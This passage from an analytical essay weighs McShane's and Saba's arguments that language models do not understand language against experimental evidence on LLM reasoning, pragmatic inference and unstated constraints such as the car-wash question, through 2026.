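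In another example, Claude tries to milk the cows quietly but kicks the bucket, which sets the dogs barking and wakes the whole house. Nobody has mentioned a bucket, but people know that milking a cow by hand involves one. The system can also reach the literal reading if its ontology has a script for milking, a stored sequence of events and participants like those in Schank's restaurant stories. Without the script, the procedure would find no bucket to refer back to, so it would choose the idiom and interpret the sentence to mean that Claude died.

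The system uses a rule of thumb to interpret "My grandmother saw her doctor yesterday." "See" could mean that a professional advises someone, that someone consults a professional, or that someone catches sight of something. Nothing in the sentence suggests that the grandmother is a professional, which excludes the first sense. The system then selects the remaining sense with the narrower requirements. Consulting takes a human subject and a professional as object, while catching sight takes any animal and any physical object, so the system selects consulting, as most people would. If the sentence adds "at the beach", the system selects catching sight instead, because the ontology does not list beaches as a typical place for an appointment.

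McShane then makes the grandmother the leading lawyer in the city, whom everybody asks for advice. She saw her doctor yesterday and Dad's chiropractor the day before, and both were dealing with malpractice suits. In this version, she gives the consultation instead of receiving it. The system could not infer this in 2017, and McShane listed it as something still to be modelled.

### The argument in four premises

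McShane makes the following points in different parts of the article and never lists them together:

1. The words of an utterance carry only part of its meaning.
2. Recovering the rest takes reasoning over knowledge of the world, the context and the speaker's goals.
3. Systems that manipulate strings of text do not compute meaning. They succeed in applications that avoid the need for it.
4. A term that people stretch to cover such systems loses its use.

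McShane concludes that researchers should stop applying "NLU" to "any system that incorporates even cursory semantic or pragmatic features". Her proposal is about the name, and she still credits statistical NLP with useful results in translation and question answering. She thinks that statistical NLP and NLU complement each other.

### What the words leave out

McShane's premise that words carry only part of the meaning is hard to dispute, and defenders of LLMs can accept it. For example, McShane notes that a person who says "I'm cold" may want a listener to close the window, to fix the problem in any way, or just to sympathise. Or suppose A says, "Gerard is gluten-free," and B answers, "But he eats pizza." B may not know that gluten-free pizza exists, may have seen Gerard eat the ordinary kind, or may want to discredit him. McShane told Gallagher (2021), in *To Reach Human-Level Intelligence,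 AI Systems Must Truly Understand Language*, that words help people get to the meaning but cannot replace it.

The computer scientist Walid Saba starts from the same premise and draws a much stronger conclusion. Speakers save effort by leaving out whatever they can assume everyone knows, and listeners fill it in. Saba calls this the "missing text phenomenon" in *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, a 2021 essay in The Gradient that cites McShane's article. He argues that machine learning works by compressing large amounts of data into one general function, whereas understanding an utterance means uncompressing it. He concludes that machine learning is incompatible with understanding language, not just bad at it.

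The argument conflates training, which compresses a large collection of text, with understanding, which expands a single utterance. A system that has compressed thousands of descriptions of farms may be able to infer a bucket when it reads about someone milking a cow, since what one speaker leaves out another often writes down. The worry does hold for facts so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down, but Saba would have to show that these are the facts listeners need.

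Saba also uses the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small." "It" refers to the suitcase, but if "big" replaces "small", "it" refers to the trophy. Saba argues that the two adjectives occur in the same contexts equally often, so statistics cannot tell the two sentences apart, and a purely data-driven system would need to see about 40 million variations to learn the pattern. The estimate assumes that such a system has to learn about suitcases, bags and briefcases separately, but neural networks represent similar words in similar ways, so what they learn about one carries over to the others. LLMs now routinely resolve such pronouns, which Saba's argument implied they could not learn to do.

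### Does understanding require a human-like route?

McShane's next premise is that recovering the rest of the meaning takes reasoning. She gives the example of a surgeon who yells "Scalpel!" at a robot assistant. A programmer could write a rule that the name of an object followed by an exclamation mark means "Hand me that object", but the rule would wrongly apply to "Nuts!" and "Lawyers!" Restricting the rule to instruments might be enough for a simple robot. If the robot can also hold a scalpel steady, turn it or put it away, it needs information about the operation and the surgeon's plans to work out which action the surgeon wants.

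McShane's argument doesn't require a machine to reason as people do. She says her systems are inspired by hypotheses about human cognition but use whatever methods are convenient for a computer. One version interprets sentences as they unfold, as people seem to, but attempts semantic analysis only when the latest word is a noun or verb. She adopted that rule for practical reasons, whether or not people do the same.

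In their 2021 book, *Linguistics for the Age of AI*, McShane and Nirenburg seem to ask for more. In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *Why neural networks aren't fit for natural language understanding*, they complain that machine-learning systems are "not humanlike", do not solve problems as a person would, and "do not rely on models of the world, language, or agency". McShane and Nirenburg depart from human processing when it suits them, so they can't easily object that a system is unlike people. Their objection about models of the world is stronger, and evidence can settle it. A network could acquire such a model in training rather than from a programmer, as the Othello experiments show on a small scale.

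The lab also puts great weight on being able to inspect a system. Anyone can open its lexicon, read the entry for "nut" and see why the system took the word to mean the food, and nobody can do the same with one of an LLM's parameters. For a doctor or a naval engineer, this is an excellent reason to prefer the lab's system. But people can't read the entry for "nut" in their own heads either, and they understand the word. Being inspectable makes a system easier to trust and repair, but understanding doesn't require it.

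If the premise requires only that some part of the system reasons, a defender of LLMs can accept it and argue that LLMs do reason, though researchers disagree about how well.

### From string matching to LLMs

McShane's example of avoiding the need for understanding is a program that searches a huge collection of text to find out when Detroit was founded. Some passages will give the fact in a form such as "It was founded 2 years later", which helps only if the program works out what "it" is and what happened two years before. The program can ignore these passages because Wikipedia has a sentence that begins "Detroit was founded on July 24, 1701". It matches the strings and returns the date without needing any record of what a city is.

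She contrasts this with dialogue, in which an agent gets each remark once, in whatever words the speaker used, and may also have to cope with unfinished thoughts and background noise. The premise is convincing for much statistical software in 2017. It does not fit LLMs nearly as well, because chatbots work in the setting that she thought would expose string matching. If a user pastes in a paragraph about two towns and asks which one "it" refers to, the chatbot cannot fall back on easier wording elsewhere.

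A weaker version of the premise still holds. An LLM's training text is so large that it contains close copies of many questions, and a model may answer those questions much as the Detroit program does. Testing whether a model works differently from that program requires questions that have no close copies in the training text.

McShane also argued in 2017 that statistical methods still required people to supply knowledge by hand. In her view, they had moved the work from writing lexicons to labelling examples, and developers asked for more labels when a system stopped improving. That was true of many systems at the time, but much less true of the GPT models that soon followed, which learned mostly from unlabelled text.

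In 2021 McShane told TechTalks that statistical machine learning "does not attempt to compute meaning" and that its practitioners treat words as if they were a good enough stand-in for meanings. She also said people can build systems that appear intelligent but "really have no idea what's going on", and gave GPT-3 as an example.

Her first statement is right about the training objective, but, as Piantadosi and Hill point out, the objective doesn't establish what the trained network contains. She offered no test of her remark about GPT-3, but a reader tried one in the article's comments, using two of its ambiguous sentences. Told that the speaker was in the kitchen and "made her duck", GPT-3 answered that she ate it. When the setting was the woods, it answered that she ducked behind a tree. Told that Elaine was holding a stick and poked the kid with it, GPT-3 answered that the kid was holding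 a baseball bat, which nobody had mentioned. When Elaine was not holding the stick, it correctly answered that the kid was. The reader thought GPT-3 had "no problem" with the examples. Three of the four answers were sensible, which is better than McShane's remark suggests, but the invented bat is the kind of mistake she had in mind.

### Saba's loud omelet

Saba has tested LLMs more systematically, though on a small scale. In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, Saba (2024) argues that asking a model to write something will always produce an impressive result, because developers built LLMs to write. Saba recommends testing understanding by giving the model a short text and asking questions about it.

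Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, gave an LLM the sentence "The waiter told Rita that the loud omelet wants another beer" and asked who wanted the beer. People quickly see that a noisy customer who ordered an omelet wants it. The LLM replied that the sentence seemed to contain an error, since omelets don't drink beer, and asked for more context. Saba blames a lack of world knowledge, because the model did not use the fact that the obvious relation between a person and an omelet is eating it. In the 2024 tests, a model again took the omelet literally.

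The example is a good one because the answer depends on something the sentence doesn't mention, but it is odd evidence for McShane's side. Her system would also find that an omelet is the wrong kind of thing to want a beer. When an agent cannot make sense of an input, one response she recommends is to ask a person for clarification, which is what the LLM did. Asking was a worse response than seeing the joke, but it was not a sign of blind string matching.

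Some of Saba's other items are doubtful. One asks what "informed" modifies in "Mary gave a very informed talk". The model answered "talk", which Saba marked wrong because Mary is the one who is informed. In standard grammar, though, the adjective does modify "talk". Several items can be read as questions about either grammar or meaning, and Saba gives the model no credit for answering the grammatical question.

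Saba's collection shows that LLMs in 2023 and 2024 missed some inferences that people make easily. Saba also claimed that LLMs will always fail in such contexts, whatever their scale. A few dozen hand-picked sentences cannot support that claim. Saba tested each one on a model that is now two or three years old and had no comparison group of people.

### The lab starts using LLMs

McShane and Nirenburg had never ruled out machine learning. Their 2017 system used a parser from Stanford's statistical toolkit, and in the 2021 book they wanted to put linguistics first, with statistics and big data as contributing resources. As LLMs improved, the lab gave them more to do. In *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Content-Centric Cognitive Agents Using LLMs*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2023) described a system that sends an LLM a series of requests to learn new lexicon entries, with an automatic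 quality check. In their 2024 book, *Agents in the Long Game of AI*, McShane, Nirenburg and English argue for hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with knowledge-based processing.

Nirenburg, McShane and Oruganti (2025), in *Metacognition in Content-Centric Computational Cognitive C4 Modeling*, report that the lab had recently moved from mainly rule-based agents to a hybrid design because of the "technological leap" that LLMs offered. The lab adds LLMs to a knowledge-based system, whereas most hybrid projects add structured knowledge to an LLM to improve it. For example, if a simulated patient has to tell a doctor that it feels better than last time, the knowledge-based part determines this content and drafts several sentences that express it, and an LLM picks the one that sounds best in context. The researchers think this job suits LLMs because it requires mastery of "the surface level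 of language" and no responsibility for what the sentence says.

The symbolic part handles the meaning and the LLM handles the words, a division that matches McShane's premise about strings and meaning almost exactly. Within a year the lab had departed from it.

In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) gave their symbolic analyser nine sentences of instructions for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel. Its lexicon lacked six of the words ("amperage", "bin", "fuse", "holder", "rating" and "retrieve") and the right senses of "pull" (as in "pull out") and "store". For each gap, the analyser produced a partial meaning representation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then proposed a new entry, using this representation, the lexicon, the ontology and 1,780 checked examples.

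For "Insert the fuse into the holder", the analyser could work out that a holder is something one can insert things into, so the word had to mean a physical object or a place. The ontology had no concept called HOLDER. According to the researchers, the LLM looked at words with similar meanings and found that "receptacle" led to CONTAINER, "socket" to ELECTRICAL-SOCKET, and "bracket" and "clip" to FASTENER. It chose CONTAINER and added that a holder is an instrument for holding. An automatic check then confirmed that the concept exists and that a container can have the added property. The LLM found no suitable concept for "power panel" or "amperage", so it proposed new ones. All nine lexicon entries and both new concepts passed the check.

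The LLM here did a version of what the symbolic system did with "nut". It worked out which concept a word expressed in context and wrote the answer in the lab's own notation for meaning. That is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs deal only with surface wording. The researchers still describe LLMs as good at recognising patterns, producing fluent text and drawing on knowledge implicit in their training data, and they contrast their own approach with statistical associations among "uninterpreted tokens". They could reply that the LLM succeeded largely because the partial analysis had narrowed down what "holder" could mean. Their experiment cannot settle the point, because they report no run in which the LLM worked without that analysis.

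The researchers call the search for "holder" a "rational reconstruction" and do not claim that the LLM went through it internally. They also object that LLMs' explanations are rationalisations after the fact, and this objection applies to the explanation of the new entry for "holder" as well. But people can inspect the entry itself and the rules that checked it.

Those rules would reject a power panel with an event as one of its parts, because parts have to be physical objects. But they allow an entry that maps "fuse" to the concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER with some added restrictions, though the two are different devices that do a similar job. The researchers accept such approximations to keep the ontology from filling up with near-duplicates. They call the experiment an initial test of viability and have not yet measured accuracy at scale.

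### Do McShane's own systems qualify?

The ship's fuse example also shows how far the lab's systems are from understanding English in general. In 2026 the lexicon still had about 30,000 senses and the ontology about 9,000 concepts, as in 2017. Common words such as "bin" and "fuse" were missing. Adding entries by hand is slow, so the lab wants LLMs to do it.

McShane acknowledged in 2017 that her lab had specified more abilities than it had implemented, and implemented more than it had formally evaluated. The formal evaluations covered choosing word senses, handling multiword expressions, resolving difficult references, and filling in missing verb phrases. Even in these evaluations, the system selected the cases it could treat. It could fill in the missing verb phrase in "when we want to be in the kitchen, we can", but not in a long sentence about a politician who threatened consequences "if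 he did not". Learning new words from large collections of text did not yet give good results. In 2021 TechTalks noted that many of the ideas in McShane and Nirenburg's book were still blueprints.

The best evidence for her systems comes from a narrow domain. In the lab's Maryland Virtual Patient, a program that trains doctors, a user recommends an "EGD" and explains that it is a diagnostic procedure. The simulated patient has no entry for the word, so it creates one under DIAGNOSTIC-PROCEDURE. Every medical procedure in its ontology has a risk level and a pain level. Both are blank for this one, so the patient asks about them. When the user says that an EGD isn't risky and is only a little uncomfortable, the patient records a risk of 0 and a pain of 0.1, and agrees to the procedure.

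The exchange is impressive because the program identified what information it lacked, asked for it, and used the answers to make a decision. But an EGD involves passing a camera down the patient's throat, and the new entry includes nothing about a camera or a throat. By any ordinary standard, the simulated patient understands "EGD" only slightly, though well enough to decide.

McShane would not mind the narrowness. She compares NLU to robotics, where people praise a machine that does one job well, and complains that critics fault language systems for not working in every domain at once. The complaint is fair, but if a program can earn the label by handling a few topics in a hospital, then "understands language" has to mean "understands this much language, about these things". People who use the phrase for LLMs could read it in a similar way, though LLMs have a far wider range and the depth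 of their understanding is in dispute.

### A matter of degree

McShane stresses that people do not fully understand everything they hear. Her example is a transcript of a student rambling about blacksmithing, full of false starts and unfinished phrases. Readers who know the topic get the gist and decide how much of the rest is worth the effort. Her agents have to do the same, and her lab uses the term "actionability" for whether an agent has understood enough to act. A robot that carries out irreversible military actions needs a full and confident interpretation, while a program that chats with an old person about photographs needs much less.

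Saba disagrees, arguing in the 2021 essay that understanding can't be approximate because a speaker has one thought in mind and the listener either recovers it or does not. On that view, the label either applies fully or not at all. But people would often fail this standard too, for instance when they hear "But he eats pizza" and can't tell what point the speaker is making.

If understanding comes in degrees, a label reserved for the deep kind needs a cut-off. McShane could say that even partial understanding has to be understanding of meaning, and that a string-matching program has none, just as someone who copies a Greek sentence letter by letter has not even partly understood it. That is a good answer for the Detroit program, but for an LLM it depends on the premise that such systems do not compute meaning, and the lab's own results with "holder" make that premise harder to defend.

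A cut-off also needs a test, and McShane does not offer one that both sides could use. She calls evaluating NLU systems by the metrics of mainstream NLP both impossible and mindless, because such metrics reward breadth and quick results. Without a shared test, though, the only way to decide which systems have earned the label is to look at how they were made. Systems with hand-written knowledge will then qualify and systems with learned knowledge will not, whatever either can do.

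Her remaining premise, that a stretched term loses its use, has some merit. When "NLU" covers both a program that sorts film reviews and one that works out why a surgeon is shouting, funders and readers cannot tell from the name which they are getting, and McShane thought the field's priorities had "squeezed almost to the point of extinction" the harder project. Drew McDermott complained about the flattering names of AI programs as early as 1976. But a word with several senses remains useful if readers can tell which one the writer means, so the premise supports specifying the sense at least as strongly as it supports reserving the word.

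Usage has moved away from McShane's. Within months of her article, the GLUE benchmark applied "natural language understanding" to tasks that a system could pass without anything like a text meaning representation. The lab's recent papers still use the term her way but don't repeat the argument for it. The 2025 paper attributes "deep natural language understanding" to its own agents, and the 2026 paper lists "true language understanding" among what trustworthy agents need. Neither discusses whether the term fits LLMs.

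Saba also wants to separate understanding from processing, but goes further. *NLU Is Not NLP++* suggests replacing the term NLU with HTU, for "human thought understanding", so that nobody confuses understanding with counting words or sorting text.

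## Whether language models' reasoning is limited, and what follows for understanding

Many critics argue that LLMs don't understand language because LLMs reason poorly. This argument assumes that a system that reasons poorly doesn't understand, but "reasoning" can easily mean something different in that assumption than in the claim that LLMs reason poorly. The best-known evidence of poor reasoning comes from arithmetic and puzzles, while understanding seems to require the kind of reasoning people do when they interpret an ordinary remark.

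In one of McShane's examples, a doctor asks a patient about recent travel. A patient who understands the question realises that the doctor may be looking for the source of an infection, so two weeks in a malaria region are relevant but the daily bus to work isn't. The patient might also mention a visitor who arrived from abroad with a fever, though the doctor didn't ask about visitors. The patient can make these inferences without being able to write a proof or do algebra.

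Formal reasoning, as in proofs and puzzles, starts from stated rules and premises. In everyday inference, a listener first has to work out the premises, because speakers leave most of them out. An LLM could be good at one and bad at the other.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) defines formal linguistic competence as knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns. English speakers show it when they accept "blick" as a possible word but not "bnick", or when they use "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They also know that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

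Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language, such as reasoning, knowing facts, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. Formal linguistic competence concerns the form of sentences, so formal reasoning belongs to functional competence, as does everyday inference.

Mahowald and colleagues base the distinction on evidence from the human brain. In scans, a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone's state of mind. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect.

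Because language and thought usually come together in people, we tend to assume that whoever talks well thinks well. Mahowald and colleagues call this a fallacy, and they think the reverse inference, from bad thinking to bad language, is equally mistaken. In 2024 they judged that LLMs had nearly reached human-level formal competence in English but that their functional competence was patchy. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, still accepts this broad picture and reports that LLMs match or surpass people on many linguistic tasks. On natural language inference, the models score well on items like those they trained on, but their scores fall quickly on other items.

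This protects LLMs from McShane's criticism less than it may appear to. If understanding a language meant formal competence, a critic who pointed to bad reasoning would be committing the fallacy. But McShane's notion of understanding includes the speaker's goals and the context, which makes it functional competence. She could accept everything in the paper, including that LLMs' functional competence is patchy, and reply that this is the competence she means. The dispute then depends on how patchy it is.

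### The kiwis and the disks

Researchers at Apple produced the two best-known experiments on the limits of LLM reasoning. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and ran 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. All 50 versions of a question had the same solution steps, so a solver who had mastered the steps should do about equally well on each version.

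Many models' scores varied when the names and numbers in the questions were changed. Google's Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the top of the range, which suggests that some of those questions were in the training data. The strongest models' scores fell less, and GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

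The researchers then added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, and so did Meta's Llama3-8B. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question beforehand usually didn't help.

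Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs copy reasoning steps from their training data and don't reason logically. But both models did the arithmetic correctly. They went wrong in deciding whether to count the small kiwis, which is a problem of reading, so the result bears more directly on understanding than a result about arithmetic would. A hurried person might make the same error, since school problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need. The researchers wrote that a child's performance wouldn't vary so much when only the names changed if the child understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any children.

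In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made a more dramatic claim after testing reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

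On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

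Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and one of the objections was decisive. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible versions of the river-crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a boat that holds three, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. No solution exists for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment with only the solvable cases, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible ones from their revised paper.

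Lawsen's other main objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens (word pieces) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to 12 or 13 disks at most. Some models stopped early and wrote that they wanted to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

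Shojaee and colleagues answered that the models went wrong long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255. This is convincing evidence that the length limit didn't cause the failures, but it doesn't show that the models lacked the method. A solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, so if errors are independent, even a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time finishes without an error in only about 8% of attempts (0.999²⁵⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). A person who knows the method could also slip somewhere in 255 moves. Occasional slips are a poor explanation for the river crossing results, though, because there Claude typically failed by about the fourth move.

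The short program doesn't prove Lawsen right either. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are standard programming exercises, so a model may have been trained on many of them. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow programs for this reason, and they cited Searle's Chinese Room to argue that a system can use a tool without understanding the problem.

### Formal reasoning in late 2026

These experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, and their results no longer describe what LLMs can do in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.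 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that the community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

Scores on hard mathematics tests have moved just as far. The top tier of FrontierMath contains problems at research level, and the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

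The hypothesis that LLMs only reproduce reasoning steps from their training data is hard to reconcile with a proof that nobody had found in more than 160 years. A checker like Lean can turn an unreliable guesser into a reliable prover by rejecting every bad step, but Lean alone can't explain the proof, because it doesn't propose steps. The system still had to produce the right ones.

Results on ordinary paid work are less one-sided. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in results Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is a large improvement in about a year, but the best agent still fails nearly six projects in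 ten.

### What a remark leaves unsaid

Linguists call what a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature. Suppose you ask Betsy how your friend Alex did at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." This is less than you asked for, so you gather that the performance was dull. If she says instead that Danny's performance was excellent, you gather that she would rather not discuss Alex's. Both examples come from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (2026). The philosopher Paul Grice explained such cases by maxims that speakers normally follow, such as giving enough information and staying on the subject. When a speaker openly breaks a maxim, the listener looks for the reason.

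Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on inferences of this kind in English and Mandarin. Some items were short scenarios that researchers had written for the purpose. Others used dialogue from a sitcom in each language, and for these, ten native speakers of each language provided a comparison. These are the English sitcom results, as the percentage of items on which each picked the intended reading or punchline:

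| | Humour | Irony | Broken maxims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 66 | 85 | 79 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 |

Gemini also beat the Mandarin speakers on humour and irony and came within a point of them on maxims. All eight models did worse on the sitcom dialogue than on the written scenarios. They also made different mistakes from people. When the models misread irony in Mandarin, they chose the literal meaning 76% of the time, compared with 15% for people.

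The sitcom scores may overstate or understate the models' abilities. Each score is based on twenty items, so Gemini's lead over the English speakers on irony amounts to two items. The correct answer to a humour item is the punchline from the broadcast script, which may have been in a model's training data, although Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognise. They also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models may do better in normal use.

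Listeners also have to fill in what an instruction leaves out. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models incomplete instructions from a speaker who relied on context to supply the rest. With no examples to learn from, the GPT model filled the gap as the speaker intended in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. When a different speaker's omissions didn't follow the context, the models mostly kept guessing from context, as some people do.

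Emotions are harder to identify, for people as well as models. In *CEI* (2026), readers have to name the feeling behind a remark such as a junior employee's "Sure, I'll handle the extra work this weekend", which might be sincere or bitter. Seven models were right about 25% of the time. *CEI* compares this with a 54% rate of majority agreement among people. If people agree so seldom, the "correct" label is often a matter of opinion, so a low score partly reflects the test itself.

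### The car wash

The clearest evidence of a lasting weakness comes from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The question is a good test of everyday inference because the answer depends on a fact too obvious for anyone to mention.

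Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that a model may correctly answer "drive" only because it favours the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, an unstated constraint applies in one version, and a tiny edit removes it in the other, such as changing a couch to a lamp, which someone can carry home. They counted a pair only if human raters preferred opposite actions in the two versions.

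Each model's selectivity is S = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is how often the model chooses the action the constraint calls for when the constraint applies, and p₀ is how often it chooses that action when the constraint doesn't apply. A model that always drives has p₁ = p₀ = 1, so S = 0. A model that chooses the action exactly when the constraint applies has S = 1.

| | Respects the constraint when it applies (p₁) | Acts on it when it doesn't apply (p₀) | Selectivity |
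|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, though the human figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it often followed one that didn't. Across all ten models, the hardest cases were those like the car wash, in which an object has to be at the destination. The models respected the constraint 73% of the time in these cases, compared with 92% or more for other kinds. When someone had to cross the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

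In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured s = log P(walk) − log P(drive) in seven models with public parameters. For a car wash, s should be negative at every distance. Instead it fell gradually as the distance grew, as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, though from a lower starting point. Six of the seven models switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made driving more likely but did not override the short distance, when it should have decided the question. This is strong evidence for the critics, but it covers only three scenarios and no commercial model.

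The weakness persists in reasoning models. Li and colleagues tested models including DeepSeek R1 on the paired questions with default reasoning settings. Asking four of the models to think step by step, list preconditions or break down the goal helped in only one of twelve comparisons. Still, the best model matched the raters by July 2026, and none of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The evidence supports the claim that most LLMs in mid-2026 were worse than people at noticing certain unstated conditions, but not the broader claim that LLMs can't do everyday inference.

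### From failure to absence

Even if LLMs make more of these mistakes than people do, critics who conclude that LLMs don't understand language must also assume that a system that makes such mistakes lacks understanding altogether.

People would fail that standard too. Native speakers missed a third of the English sitcom jokes in PILAPS, and trained raters acted on a nonexistent constraint in about one case in ten, but nobody concludes that they don't understand English. A critic can fairly reply that the kind of mistake matters more than the number, because taking an ironic remark literally is a worse misreading than choosing the wrong subtle interpretation. The larger share of literal errors among models is therefore stronger evidence against their understanding than their lower scores.

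A cut-off for understanding is also hard to justify. Selectivity in Li and colleagues' experiment runs from 0.41 to 0.88, with no obvious place to put one. If the cut-off is the human figure, DeepSeek V4 Pro understands unstated conditions and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.04 below it, doesn't. It is more natural to say that some models are better at this than others.

Linguists separate competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion with limited memory and attention. An error may come from either. Lappin discusses the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car," in which a model has to match "holds" to "the man" and ignore the other nouns. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that several models did this almost perfectly when "near the cabinet" was left out, but worse than chance when it was included. Lampinen later pointed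 out that people in such experiments had received instructions, while the models had not. He found that a model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people when it was first given two example sentences. This model was different from the earlier ones and larger, so the examples may not explain the whole change, but both models he tested improved further with eight examples.

A model may also fail a test for a reason other than the one the test's name suggests. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." If the bag is opaque, the person will think it holds chocolate. GPT-3.5 handled this version but often went wrong when the bag was transparent, which looked like a failure to track what other people believe. Many of these errors disappeared when Pi and colleagues spelled out that a person can see through a transparent bag. The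 model could represent the person's belief but had not inferred how the transparent bag would affect it.

Some researchers explain the car-wash mistakes in the same way. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility under numbers and practical details, such as a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and refused to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. This figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept items that a strong model had failed, and they report no human scores. They then looked at cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers conclude that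 the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence".

That conclusion goes too far. The follow-up covered only cases in which the model had spotted the problem, so it was likely to know the relevant fact. The follow-up can't explain the cases in which a model drew up a full plan without noticing anything, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. The excuse also fits everyday inference worse than it fits a long puzzle. Someone who knows how to move the disks but slips at move 40 has the ability that the puzzle tests. But understanding a remark requires recalling the right fact unprompted. A patient who knows that malaria comes from mosquito bites abroad, but mentions only the bus to work when the doctor asks about travel, has misunderstood the question.

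But the patient has misunderstood that particular question. A system that recommends walking to the tyre shop has misread one request, and if it does so regularly, it is bad at requests of that type. It may still understand "Where is the tyre shop?" well. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably, separately from whether it has beliefs and desires of its own. For McShane's purposes, regular failures at one kind of inference count against understanding of that kind, but a critic who wants to deny understanding in general has to show failures across most of the kinds that conversation needs. The results on implicature and incomplete instructions make that hard to show.

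### From theorems to remarks

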